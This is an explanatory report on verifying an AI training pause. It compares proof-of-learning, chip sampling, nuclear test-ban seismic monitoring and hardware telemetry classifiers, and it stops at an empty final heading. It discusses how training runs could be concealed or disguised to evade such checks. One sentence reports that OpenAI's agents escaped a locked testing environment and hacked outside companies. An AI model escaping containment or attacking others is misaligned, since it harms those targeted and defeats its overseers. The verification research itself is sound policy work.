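# Verifying that AI training has stopped: what arms-control methods can and cannot show

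## Why stopping is harder to prove than training

Verifying a training pause means showing, to an outsider's satisfaction, that an AI developer has stopped making new models. For decades, arms-control inspectors and monitoring networks have had similar tasks, such as showing that a state is not testing nuclear weapons, hiding warheads or producing chemical weapons. In each case, they have to show that something is absent, so there is no object to produce and examine.

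An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that store what the model has learned, so copying the weights copies the model. Training is computation that changes the weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard form of one training step. The computer takes a small batch of data, measures the model's error on it, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves each one slightly. In symbols, W_new = W_old − η × g, where g is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to the weights) and η sets the size of the move. A large training run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Training includes pretraining on huge bodies of text, as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

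A training pause is a promise not to train models, or not to train above a stated size, for a period. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A pause still permits inference, which is running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Data centres therefore stay busy, often with the same chips that could be used for training.

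The question became practical in the summer of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the experts' explanation that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party that can check whether a slowdown is really happening. Anthropic had written in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that it expects that it would slow down or pause if other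 developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, and had warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". By November, Larsen and Dean (2026) had proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they divide their computing capacity and that an independent auditor check the figures.

### A proof of training and its limit

That same July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rival trying to confirm that pause would have had little evidence beyond Altman's statement. Confirming that OpenAI had trained a particular model would be easier, because a procedure for that exists,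 at least in theory.

Jia and colleagues call it proof-of-learning. They designed it for commercial disputes, in which a developer wants to show that a leaked model is its own, or a customer who has farmed out training to other people's computers wants to know that they did the work. The party whose work is under examination is the prover, and the party that examines it is the verifier. During training the prover keeps a log with four kinds of entry:

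- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals;
- a list of the data items that went into each step;
- a short digital fingerprint of those data, so that nobody can swap them afterwards;
- the settings of the run, such as the step size.

The verifier first checks that the weights in the first checkpoint either pass a statistical test for randomness, as fresh weights should, or come from an earlier model that has its own proof. The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the recorded training steps from the first of each pair on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second. Hardware and software introduce small random differences, so the two rarely match exactly, and the verifier accepts any result within a set distance. To reduce the work, Jia and colleagues re-run only the steps between the checkpoints whose weights differ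 most in each pass through the data, where a forger's shortcuts should be easiest to see.

Their defence against forgery rests on their analysis that reconstructing a plausible series of checkpoints from finished weights takes at least as much work as training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They describe attacks such as joining segments from different runs, and they think it is unclear which additional checks would rule out every forgery.

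Even a perfect proof shows only that this model came from these data by these steps. A developer who trained two models, one openly and one in secret, can submit a flawless log for the first, with every checkpoint reproducible, and leave out the second. The log contains no information about the other chips in the building, or about the same chips a week later. During a pause, a developer who has stopped has no run to log, so its log will be identical to the empty one a cheating developer submits.

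Proofs of what happened can still help rule out other activity if they cover everything. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring scheme on this principle. Each AI chip would save fingerprints of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the owner would have to produce a matching training log for each fingerprint. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and look for fingerprints without a matching log and for signs of tampering with the recorder. Refusing to cooperate would itself arouse suspicion, as in a financial audit. The scheme needs a full list of who owns which chips, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the chip supply chain.

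*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an easier method, which is to match every publicly available model to a verified training run and conclude that a significant unverified run is unlikely. This becomes less reliable as developers leave more of their models unreleased. OpenAI told Nolan that one of the two models in its July incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. This method would have missed that model.

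### Three claims inside one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asks whether each state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues started from these two questions and refined them for AI. For a training pause, they break "no training happened" into three claims about clusters, which are groups of chips under one owner's control that can work together.

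1. **Declared uses are as described.** If the owner reports that a cluster spent the month answering chatbot queries, it did.
2. **Declared clusters have no undeclared uses.** Nobody fitted in a training run at night, or on a tenth of the chips.
3. **No undeclared clusters exist.** The owner has no further data centre, and no large scattered collection of chips, that is missing from the declaration.

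Their full framework also includes a check that declared uses have the properties the rules require, such as a passed safety test. This check adds little under a pause, because an accurate description of a cluster's work already shows whether the work was training and how large it was.

Proof-of-learning addresses only the first claim. That is enough to verify a rule that requires an activity, such as a company running the model its customers are paying for. Verifying a prohibition requires the other two claims as well. A pause requires less proof than some other prohibitions because a verifier need not confirm the details of work that is not AI development. According to Baker and colleagues, it can be enough to establish how much computing went into development and how much into everything else. For the second claim, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International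 Agreements About AI Development* that a data centre would have to account for its chips' activity until too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. They consider this difficult against a determined state.

If all three claims are true, no large-scale training can have taken place. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. But a violator needs to make only one of the claims false, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. A regime's overall chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest part, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres helps little if hiding another one is easy. A violator could also split the work between unreported time at a declared site and a hidden site, keeping each portion too small to trigger the relevant check. To counter this, Baker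 and colleagues suggest a buffer, with the threshold for each check set at, say, half the threshold in the rule.

The industry's present layout is a poor guide to where a violation would occur. As long as large training runs are legal, they tend to happen in a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that under a prohibition, a state would covertly spread a run over many smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Monitoring may therefore have to cover facilities that would be of no interest today.

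### What a random sample can find

A verifier can rarely examine every chip, container or site, so most checks of absence depend at some point on a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the items is in violation and the verifier picks one at random. The chance of missing the violation is 1 − f. If the verifier picks n items independently, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − f)^n, so the detection probability is

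1 − (1 − f)^n.

If an owner with 50,000 chips has used 500 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run, inspecting 100 chips at random gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Inspecting 230 raises it to 90 per cent, and 300 to 95 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the total number of chips, so an owner with five million chips, 1 per cent of them in violation, would also require 230 inspections for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

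By contrast, a violation of fixed size becomes harder to detect as the stock of chips grows, because it uses a smaller fraction of them. By Shavit's figures, a run as large as GPT-3's, spread over a year, needs only about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. To catch it with 90 per cent probability within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine 243 chips a year if the owner has 1,000 chips, about 24,000 if the owner has 100,000, and 2.4 million if the owner has ten million. A run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, some 40,000 times larger, would take 58 inspections a year even in the stock of ten million. For an intermediate case, a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year and a staff of about 232, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021.

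So sampling is much better at finding large violations than small ones. If only one of 10,000 servers holds the evidence, inspectors must open 9,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Shavit accepts this limit and leaves small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models, outside the scheme. Sampling of this kind could not verify a pause on all training, however small, without an impractical number of inspections.

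The formula also assumes that the owner cannot predict the sample or move items to avoid it, and that every inspection of a violating item detects the violation. If an inspection does so only with probability q, q × f replaces f. In Shavit's design, a chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average, so about 5 per cent of the chips in a forbidden run would have no fingerprint from a given 30-day period, and q is about 0.95. This lowers the chance of detection only slightly. A faulty list lowers it far more, because chips missing from the list can never enter the sample, and inspecting more of the listed chips does not help.

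### How much a clean search proves

When a search finds nothing, a violation becomes less likely. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. Let v be the probability of a violation before the search and p the detection probability, and assume for the moment that the search never accuses a compliant party. After a clean search the probability of a violation is

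v(1 − p) / [v(1 − p) + (1 − v)].

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is training in secret, and its inspectors would catch such a run 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 200 involve a violation and the inspectors catch 180 of them. The other 820 searches come back clean, but 20 of those missed a violation, so a clean search lowers the probability of secret training from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. A second clean search of equal quality, with an independent chance of success, would lower it to about 0.25 per cent. It would reach zero only if the inspectors were certain to catch a violation. A more suspicious government that began at 50 per cent would still be at 9 per cent after the same first search.

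This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 20 per cent consists of a 10 per cent chance of cheating at declared data centres and a 10 per cent chance of cheating at a hidden one, and the inspectors visit only declared sites. If they find nothing, the overall probability falls to about 12 per cent. Even flawless inspections of the declared sites, repeated every month, could not push it below 11 per cent, because they cannot detect cheating at a hidden site. To go lower, the government needs a different kind of search. Baker and colleagues accept that any verdict on compliance will be a probability, and mention 90 per cent as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient.

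Searches also produce false alarms. Suppose the chance of a violation is 2 per cent, and inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations but also raise an alarm over 5 per cent of compliant parties. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then point to a real violation, and a regime with that record would have trouble persuading anyone to act even when an alarm was correct.

### Four quantities and the tools that improve them

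Every verification regime has to settle four quantities, whether or not its treaty states them: the size of the violation it aims to catch, the detection probability, the false-alarm rate and the time to detection. These trade off against each other. Catching smaller violations requires more inspections or lowers the chance of detection, and a more sensitive test usually produces more false alarms. Faster detection also costs more. Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, cost rises roughly in proportion to the frequency of checks.

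Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a fingerprint taken before a run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation. Early detection is especially important for AI because, as Shavit points out, people can copy finished weights undetected and use them on consumer hardware. Inspectors who arrive after a run has ended may learn who broke the agreement, but the model will already exist. Shavit therefore proposes searching for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling continuously, so that inspectors can catch a run before it finishes.

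Arms control has several tools for improving these figures. Signatures are physical effects of an activity that an outsider can measure, such as the seismic wave from an explosion or the pattern of a data centre's power use. A declared baseline is a party's reported inventory of sites, materials or chips, which inspectors compare with what they later find. Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to places that another party suspects, whether or not they were declared. Secret-preserving checks let the host show whether it is complying without revealing a warhead's design or a model's weights to the inspector.

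## How the nuclear test ban detects explosions

The shock from an underground explosion is probably the signature that arms-control monitors understand best. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1996, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Its main check is the International Monitoring System, a set of sensors covering the whole planet that the CTBT Organization (CTBTO) builds and runs from Vienna. A test at a secret site shakes the ground as much as a test at a declared one, so the system can monitor both without a list of test sites.

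### The sensors

The full system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use four technologies, whose planned numbers appear in *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*:

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
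| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

The laboratories support the radionuclide stations. Every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground, so the seismic stations matter most in practice.

By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). The last infrasound station that the United States was obliged to provide, in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Certified stations can still break down, and the hydroacoustic network did not reach full coverage until 2026, after a repair announced in the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

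### From a tremor to a bulletin

On 27 February 2022, the stations recorded a magnitude 4.8 seismic event near Lop Nor, the site in western China where the country carried out its nuclear tests. The event was large enough and close enough to the site that someone had to determine its cause.

Detection starts with software that picks signals out of the noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method. For each station, the software keeps a running average of the amplitude over a short window and another over a long window, which measures the background noise. When a wave arrives, the short average jumps, and the software logs an arrival once the ratio of short to long passes a set level. Many stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over an area from a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres across. Combining their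 recordings strengthens a wave that crosses all of them and averages out much of the noise. In theory, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can pick up a signal a quarter as strong as one sensor could, though in practice the gain is somewhat smaller.

A single arrival gives little more than a time at one station. The International Data Centre in Vienna therefore looks for a place and time of origin that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Its software runs this search in three stages and produces an automatic list of events. Analysts then review the list and publish the results as the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which gives each event's location, time, depth and magnitude. About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and the analysts find the rest in other ways, including searching from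 scratch. States receive both the bulletin and the underlying data.

The bulletin leaves out many small events. It lists more than 5,000 events in a wide area around Lop Nor between 2003 and 2025. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion, so Kitov could estimate how many of each size there should have been. The counts follow the expected trend down to a magnitude of about 4.0, and below that they fall increasingly short. A magnitude 4.8 event is well above the size at which the bulletin starts to miss many events.

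### Earthquake or explosion

Explosions and earthquakes move the ground differently. An explosion pushes outward in every direction within a fraction of a second. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, over a larger area and a longer time.

The classic test for telling an explosion from an earthquake compares two measures of size. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from compressional waves that travel through the Earth's interior and vibrate about once a second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) comes from much slower waves, with periods of around 20 seconds, that travel along the surface. A small, sudden source such as an explosion produces strong body waves and weak surface waves. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the explosion's Ms is typically about one unit lower, which means its surface waves are about ten times smaller. Depth also helps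 identify earthquakes, because many start more than ten kilometres down, deeper than anyone can dig a test shaft.

For small events, the surface waves are lost in the noise, so analysts instead use the ratio of compressional waves to shear waves at nearby stations. Shear waves move the ground from side to side, and an explosion generates few of them directly. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, applied this comparison to North Korea's nuclear tests and six of their aftershocks. The two groups were 20 or more standard deviations apart, so the chance of confusing them was negligible. Kitov and Rozhkov warn that the result covers only those aftershocks and can't be applied directly to ordinary earthquakes in the same area.

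This kind of evidence indicates that the 2022 event near Lop Nor was an earthquake. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's past tests. The signals were also clearest in central Asia and Alaska and weaker in China, Europe and Australia. They think this is probably because the source sent out more energy in some directions than in others, as a slipping fault does. An explosion would have radiated compressional waves more evenly.

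Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces much the same signal. The noble-gas stations can supply that evidence by detecting xenon. Nuclear fission creates several radioactive forms of this gas, which hardly reacts with anything and so can seep out through cracks in the rock. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts must compare the proportions of the different forms and use weather models to trace the air back to its source. The most useful form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. Finding xenon of the right kind is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, but its absence is only weak evidence that no explosion took place. A station in Japan detected xenon about 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test.

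The seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017. The last test also shows that analysts must still distinguish explosions from other seismic events after a clear detection. *Properties of three seismic events in September 2017* (2017) used the recorded waves to infer the forces at the source of each event. The test itself, at magnitude 6.3, was mainly an explosion. A second event on the same day, at magnitude 4.6, was mainly an inward collapse. A third, at magnitude 3.4, followed on 23 September, and China's earthquake centre at first called it a suspected explosion. The later analysis attributed about 74 per cent of it to slip on a fault and about 25 per cent to an outward push of unclear origin. The early report was therefore close to a false alarm, even at a closely watched test site. The tests have triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes since 2017,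 according to *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026), so there have been many more chances for false alarms.

### How small an explosion the network can catch

To turn a magnitude into an explosive yield, seismologists use formulas fitted to past tests. A standard one for hard rock is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero and mb is 4.45. For 0.1 kiloton, or 100 tonnes, the logarithm is −1 and mb is 3.70. Each tenfold cut in yield lowers the magnitude by 0.75. The constants depend on the rock, and the same explosion in soft, dry ground would give a lower reading. If the 2022 earthquake had been a test in hard rock, its magnitude of 4.8 would have meant a yield of about 3 kilotons.

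*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, gives the network's design goal as 1 kiloton and its actual sensitivity as about 500 tonnes. Floyd also uses 500 tonnes, which is roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and corresponds to a magnitude of 4.2 by the formula. The bulletin lists nearly all events around Lop Nor of magnitude 4.0 (about 250 tonnes) or above, and many smaller ones. The 500-tonne and 250-tonne figures differ because identifying an event takes a stronger signal than noticing it.

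A tester can also muffle an explosion, which specialists call decoupling. If muffling divides the apparent yield by a factor D, the magnitude falls by

0.75 × log10(D).

A 2012 study of the treaty by the US National Academies of Sciences examined how far a test could be muffled. The largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in salt, and the study's estimate for hard rock was 20 to 40 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). This would lower the magnitude by about 1.4 in salt and by 1.0 to 1.2 in hard rock. A 1-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 40 would look like a 25-tonne explosion and register at about magnitude 3.25, well below the level at which the CTBTO can identify it. However, testers could not count on getting the full reduction, which the study considered a serious difficulty for them. It concluded that evasion was credible only below a few kilotons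 worldwide, and at most a few hundred tonnes in well-monitored places.

Monitors can lower the detection threshold by looking for signals that match the recording of an earlier event. Kitov puts the improvement at about a factor of ten. In earlier trials, analysts who checked the matches found 50 to 70 per cent more valid events than the official bulletin listed. At known nuclear test sites the method might reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less, according to a 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report cited by Liang. For stations in the region, it works only if the earlier event was within several kilometres of the new one, so it is much less useful for detecting a test at a new site. Governments are still studying muffled explosions directly. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect such explosions, according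 to Singh (2026), *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

### The event of 22 June 2020

In 2026, the United States and China disagreed about an event far below the threshold. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. DiNanno also said that China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation groundless.

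Floyd replied the same day that the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the exact time, 9:18 UTC, and a magnitude of 2.75. A monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded the signal. Floyd (2026) then said in a second statement that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", both far below the 500-tonne level. According to the statement, these data alone were not enough to assess the cause of the events with confidence.

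The second statement is more informative, but people had already taken the first as clearing China. China's ambassador in Vienna used it to rebut the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no seismic event at the site in public databases and cites the first statement as support. But Floyd could have issued that statement whether or not China had set off a 10-tonne nuclear explosion that morning, so it is hardly evidence either way.

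The signal was very small for the site. Ten Chinese tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the weakest would have moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event.

The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75. Yeaw estimated 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion, or 5 tonnes of conventional explosive, and New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* notes that this estimate assumes no muffling. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so a twofold difference from Yeaw's 10 tonnes is unsurprising at this size. SWP multiplies the 10 tonnes by a muffling factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes, and argues that such a yield points to a nuclear explosion because the experiments that the treaty allows are smaller. This argument is circular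 because the large yield depends on assuming that China muffled the explosion. By Yeaw's figures, 5 tonnes of conventional explosive, which the treaty permits, would have produced the same signal.

The evidence about the type of source is better, but still limited. Newsday reported that Yeaw called the event a "probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal did not look like mining. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, independently found the same small signal. The compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, and NORSAR had only one good station. Ben Dando, who heads its verification work, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a natural event remained possible.

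The second signal is also inconclusive. SWP interprets it as the ground collapsing after a muffled explosion. The coordinates in Floyd's statement place the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse at the explosion site. But location estimates for such weak signals can be far off, so the distance is only weak evidence against SWP's interpretation.

Small signals are also common in the region. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with the matching method and found 30 candidate events around Lop Nor, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin listed only one, a magnitude 3.87 event 80 minutes after the disputed signal. The timing of the candidates suggests that mining and other industrial work caused most of them. Analysts have not yet reviewed them, and detecting more events is not enough to identify their causes.

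CSIS found that satellite images could not settle whether China had conducted nuclear tests with an explosive yield. In April 2026, the *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026) nonetheless said flatly that China had. The public seismic record does not justify this confidence, though the United States may hold secret evidence that does.

### What "no test detected" means

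The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in cases like this one, but neither is available because the treaty has never entered into force. It cannot do so until 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The United States told the UN in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). For now, the five recognised nuclear powers refrain from testing under voluntary moratoria, and the CTBTO collects data but cannot fully enforce the ban.

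Even if the treaty were in force, the network would only supply data, and the member states would judge compliance. "No test detected" means that the network has recorded no event identifiable as a nuclear explosion, which in practice covers unmuffled explosions above about 500 tonnes. A clean record therefore makes a secret unmuffled test of several kilotons very unlikely but barely changes the probability of a 10-tonne test.

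The ban applies to nuclear explosions of any size. As the United States interprets it, any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction is a violation, while experiments that stop short of one are legal. Such American experiments release nuclear energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, by SWP's figures. No seismic network could verify compliance at that boundary, and the negotiators accepted this gap in verification rather than write a permitted yield into the treaty.

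How much the gap matters depends on what a state can learn from tests that fall within it. According to the National Academies study, tests below 100 tonnes are useful for checking a weapon's safety and developing simple low-yield devices. With tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton, a state could work on better designs and try out compact weapons. Such tests would be useful, especially to China, which has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. But a state would learn much less from them than from a full-scale test of a large modern warhead, which the network would easily detect.

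### Why the method works

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a second, so a distant station records a sharp jump above the background noise. A tester cannot spread that energy over a year to stay below the noise, but an AI developer can stretch out a training run in that way, as in Shavit's GPT-3 example.

The waves also cross borders, so China could not stop the signal from reaching Makanchi, more than 700 kilometres from Lop Nor. Because other countries have their own seismometers, NORSAR could check the American account without permission from the United States, China or the treaty organization in Vienna. Distance reduces sensitivity, so it matters that China, according to Yeaw, refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States permits near its Nevada site.

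At yields of several kilotons, almost nothing the treaty permits looks like a violation. Earthquakes are the main source of confusion, and they differ from explosions in physical ways that a tester cannot control. This advantage shrinks as the yield falls. At 5 or 10 tonnes, monitors have to distinguish a nuclear explosion from quarry blasts, legal experiments and many small earthquakes, and the 2020 case stalled on this problem.

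A large training run uses far more energy than a small nuclear test releases, but that does not necessarily make it easier to detect. One kiloton is about 1.2 gigawatt-hours, which a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses in 12 hours. The data centre draws this energy steadily, and it may draw about the same amount when it is only answering chatbot queries.

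## What physical traces AI training leaves

If an agreement shuts a data centre down, any large power draw there is suspicious. If the agreement lets the site go on serving users, the verifier has to work out whether the power is going to training or inference.

### A data centre that is switched off

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and in most modern AI data centres the equipment that removes this heat stands outdoors, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group counts cooling units and fans in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the chips could use. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

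These estimates give a site's capacity, but other evidence is needed to show whether the site is running. A satellite photograph of Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre shows cars at the entrances and coloured streaks made by many of the fans as they turned. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats this as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Thermal cameras can record a site's heat. SynMax, which sells this kind of analysis, used a drone to photograph a 120-megawatt unit of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and found the heat exchangers uniformly warm. Cold heat exchangers would have meant that the chips were idle or that there was no power.

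Satellites can take thermal images of computing facilities. In January 2026 the company SatVu released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. It showed heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). SatVu says such images can show whether a whole facility is active or only certain sections. SatVu has a product to sell, but the physics is simple, since running chips give off heat. A bitcoin mine is also a fair stand-in for an AI data centre when the only question is whether thousands of chips are running.

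Satellite images alone can miss AI training. A site could run between two satellite passes, and Epoch notes that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious outdoor cooling. A small amount of remaining activity can also matter. By Epoch's figures, Eagle Mountain uses 133 megawatts and has the computing capacity of 151,000 H100 chips, or about 1,100 H100s per megawatt. Running at full capacity for 30 days, 1,100 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times what it took to train GPT-3. A thermal image might well miss one megawatt of heat at a site of that size, so the verifier also needs a meter on the power cable.

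It is easier to verify that a site's power has been cut than that its chips are idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Ten thousand idle A100s would draw 0.6 to 1 megawatt, and the verifier would have to decide whether that was too much for an idle site. If the site is disconnected, the meter reads close to zero and the cooling equipment stays cold. After some weeks, the verifier can be nearly certain that nobody is training a large model there. False alarms should be rare, because no permitted activity would use much power. However, most sites would stay on during a pause to serve users.

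### The three parts of a training step

To tell whether a data centre that still answers users' queries is also training a model, a verifier needs to detect some physical effect of changing the model's weights. Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, and inference uses only the forward pass.

In the **forward pass**, the chips run a batch of data through the model and produce an output. During training, they also save each layer's intermediate results, which takes up memory.

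In the **backward pass**, the chips start from the error in the output and work back through the layers to calculate the gradient for every weight. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing and energy as running it through the model once. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a constraint that no disguise can remove. However, a verifier cannot just look for three times the power. A busy chip already runs near its power limit, so the extra work mostly takes extra time, and the verifier does not know how much text the chip has processed.

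In the **optimizer update**, the chips use the gradients to change the weights. This involves little arithmetic, but the chips have to read every weight from memory and write it back, usually along with running averages kept for each weight. They spend much of this time waiting for memory and draw less power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this short, low-power period makes training stand out most.

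A chip that is training tends to hold more in memory, and its power use rises and falls in a repeating pattern. Inference is more varied. When a chatbot reads a long prompt, the chip does a burst of heavy arithmetic, but when it writes the answer word by word, memory speed is usually the limit. At any given moment, some of this work looks much like training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference settings on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35 per cent), the figure was in the range typical of training. They concluded that a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time. Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from inference, because much of its computing is inference.

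### Readings from the chip itself

Recent Nvidia chips already report readings on their own operation, and Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Collecting the readings does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain none of the model's weights or data.

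The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second stretch, their software calculated 166 features, such as averages, trends and repeating patterns. A classifier then combined the votes of 400 decision trees to predict whether the chip was training.

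The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs that Rahman and Tajdari had held back for testing. It recognised 98.90 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. When they built it with data from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was still at least 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work.

The disguised runs belonged to 20 families, which Rahman and Tajdari developed over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. The original classifier recognised some families less than 10 per cent of the time. Once it had examples of a family, it caught every run in it. To estimate how well it would detect an unfamiliar disguise, they withheld one family at a time from the classifier's examples and tested it on that family. The average detection rate was 95.2 per cent. Including the hardest disguises, whose designers could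 study the classifier, lowered the average to 92.2 per cent. The lowest rate for any family was 42.6 per cent. Training spread over several chips was harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it in each family.

Real detection rates could well be lower. The same two people designed the disguises and the classifier, and a government with more time and money might invent better disguises. None of the runs used more than eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari also say they did not test servers handling many users at once, which would be a data centre's main work during a pause. The false-positive rate for a real chatbot service may therefore be higher or lower than 3.06 per cent.

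### A probe on the power cable

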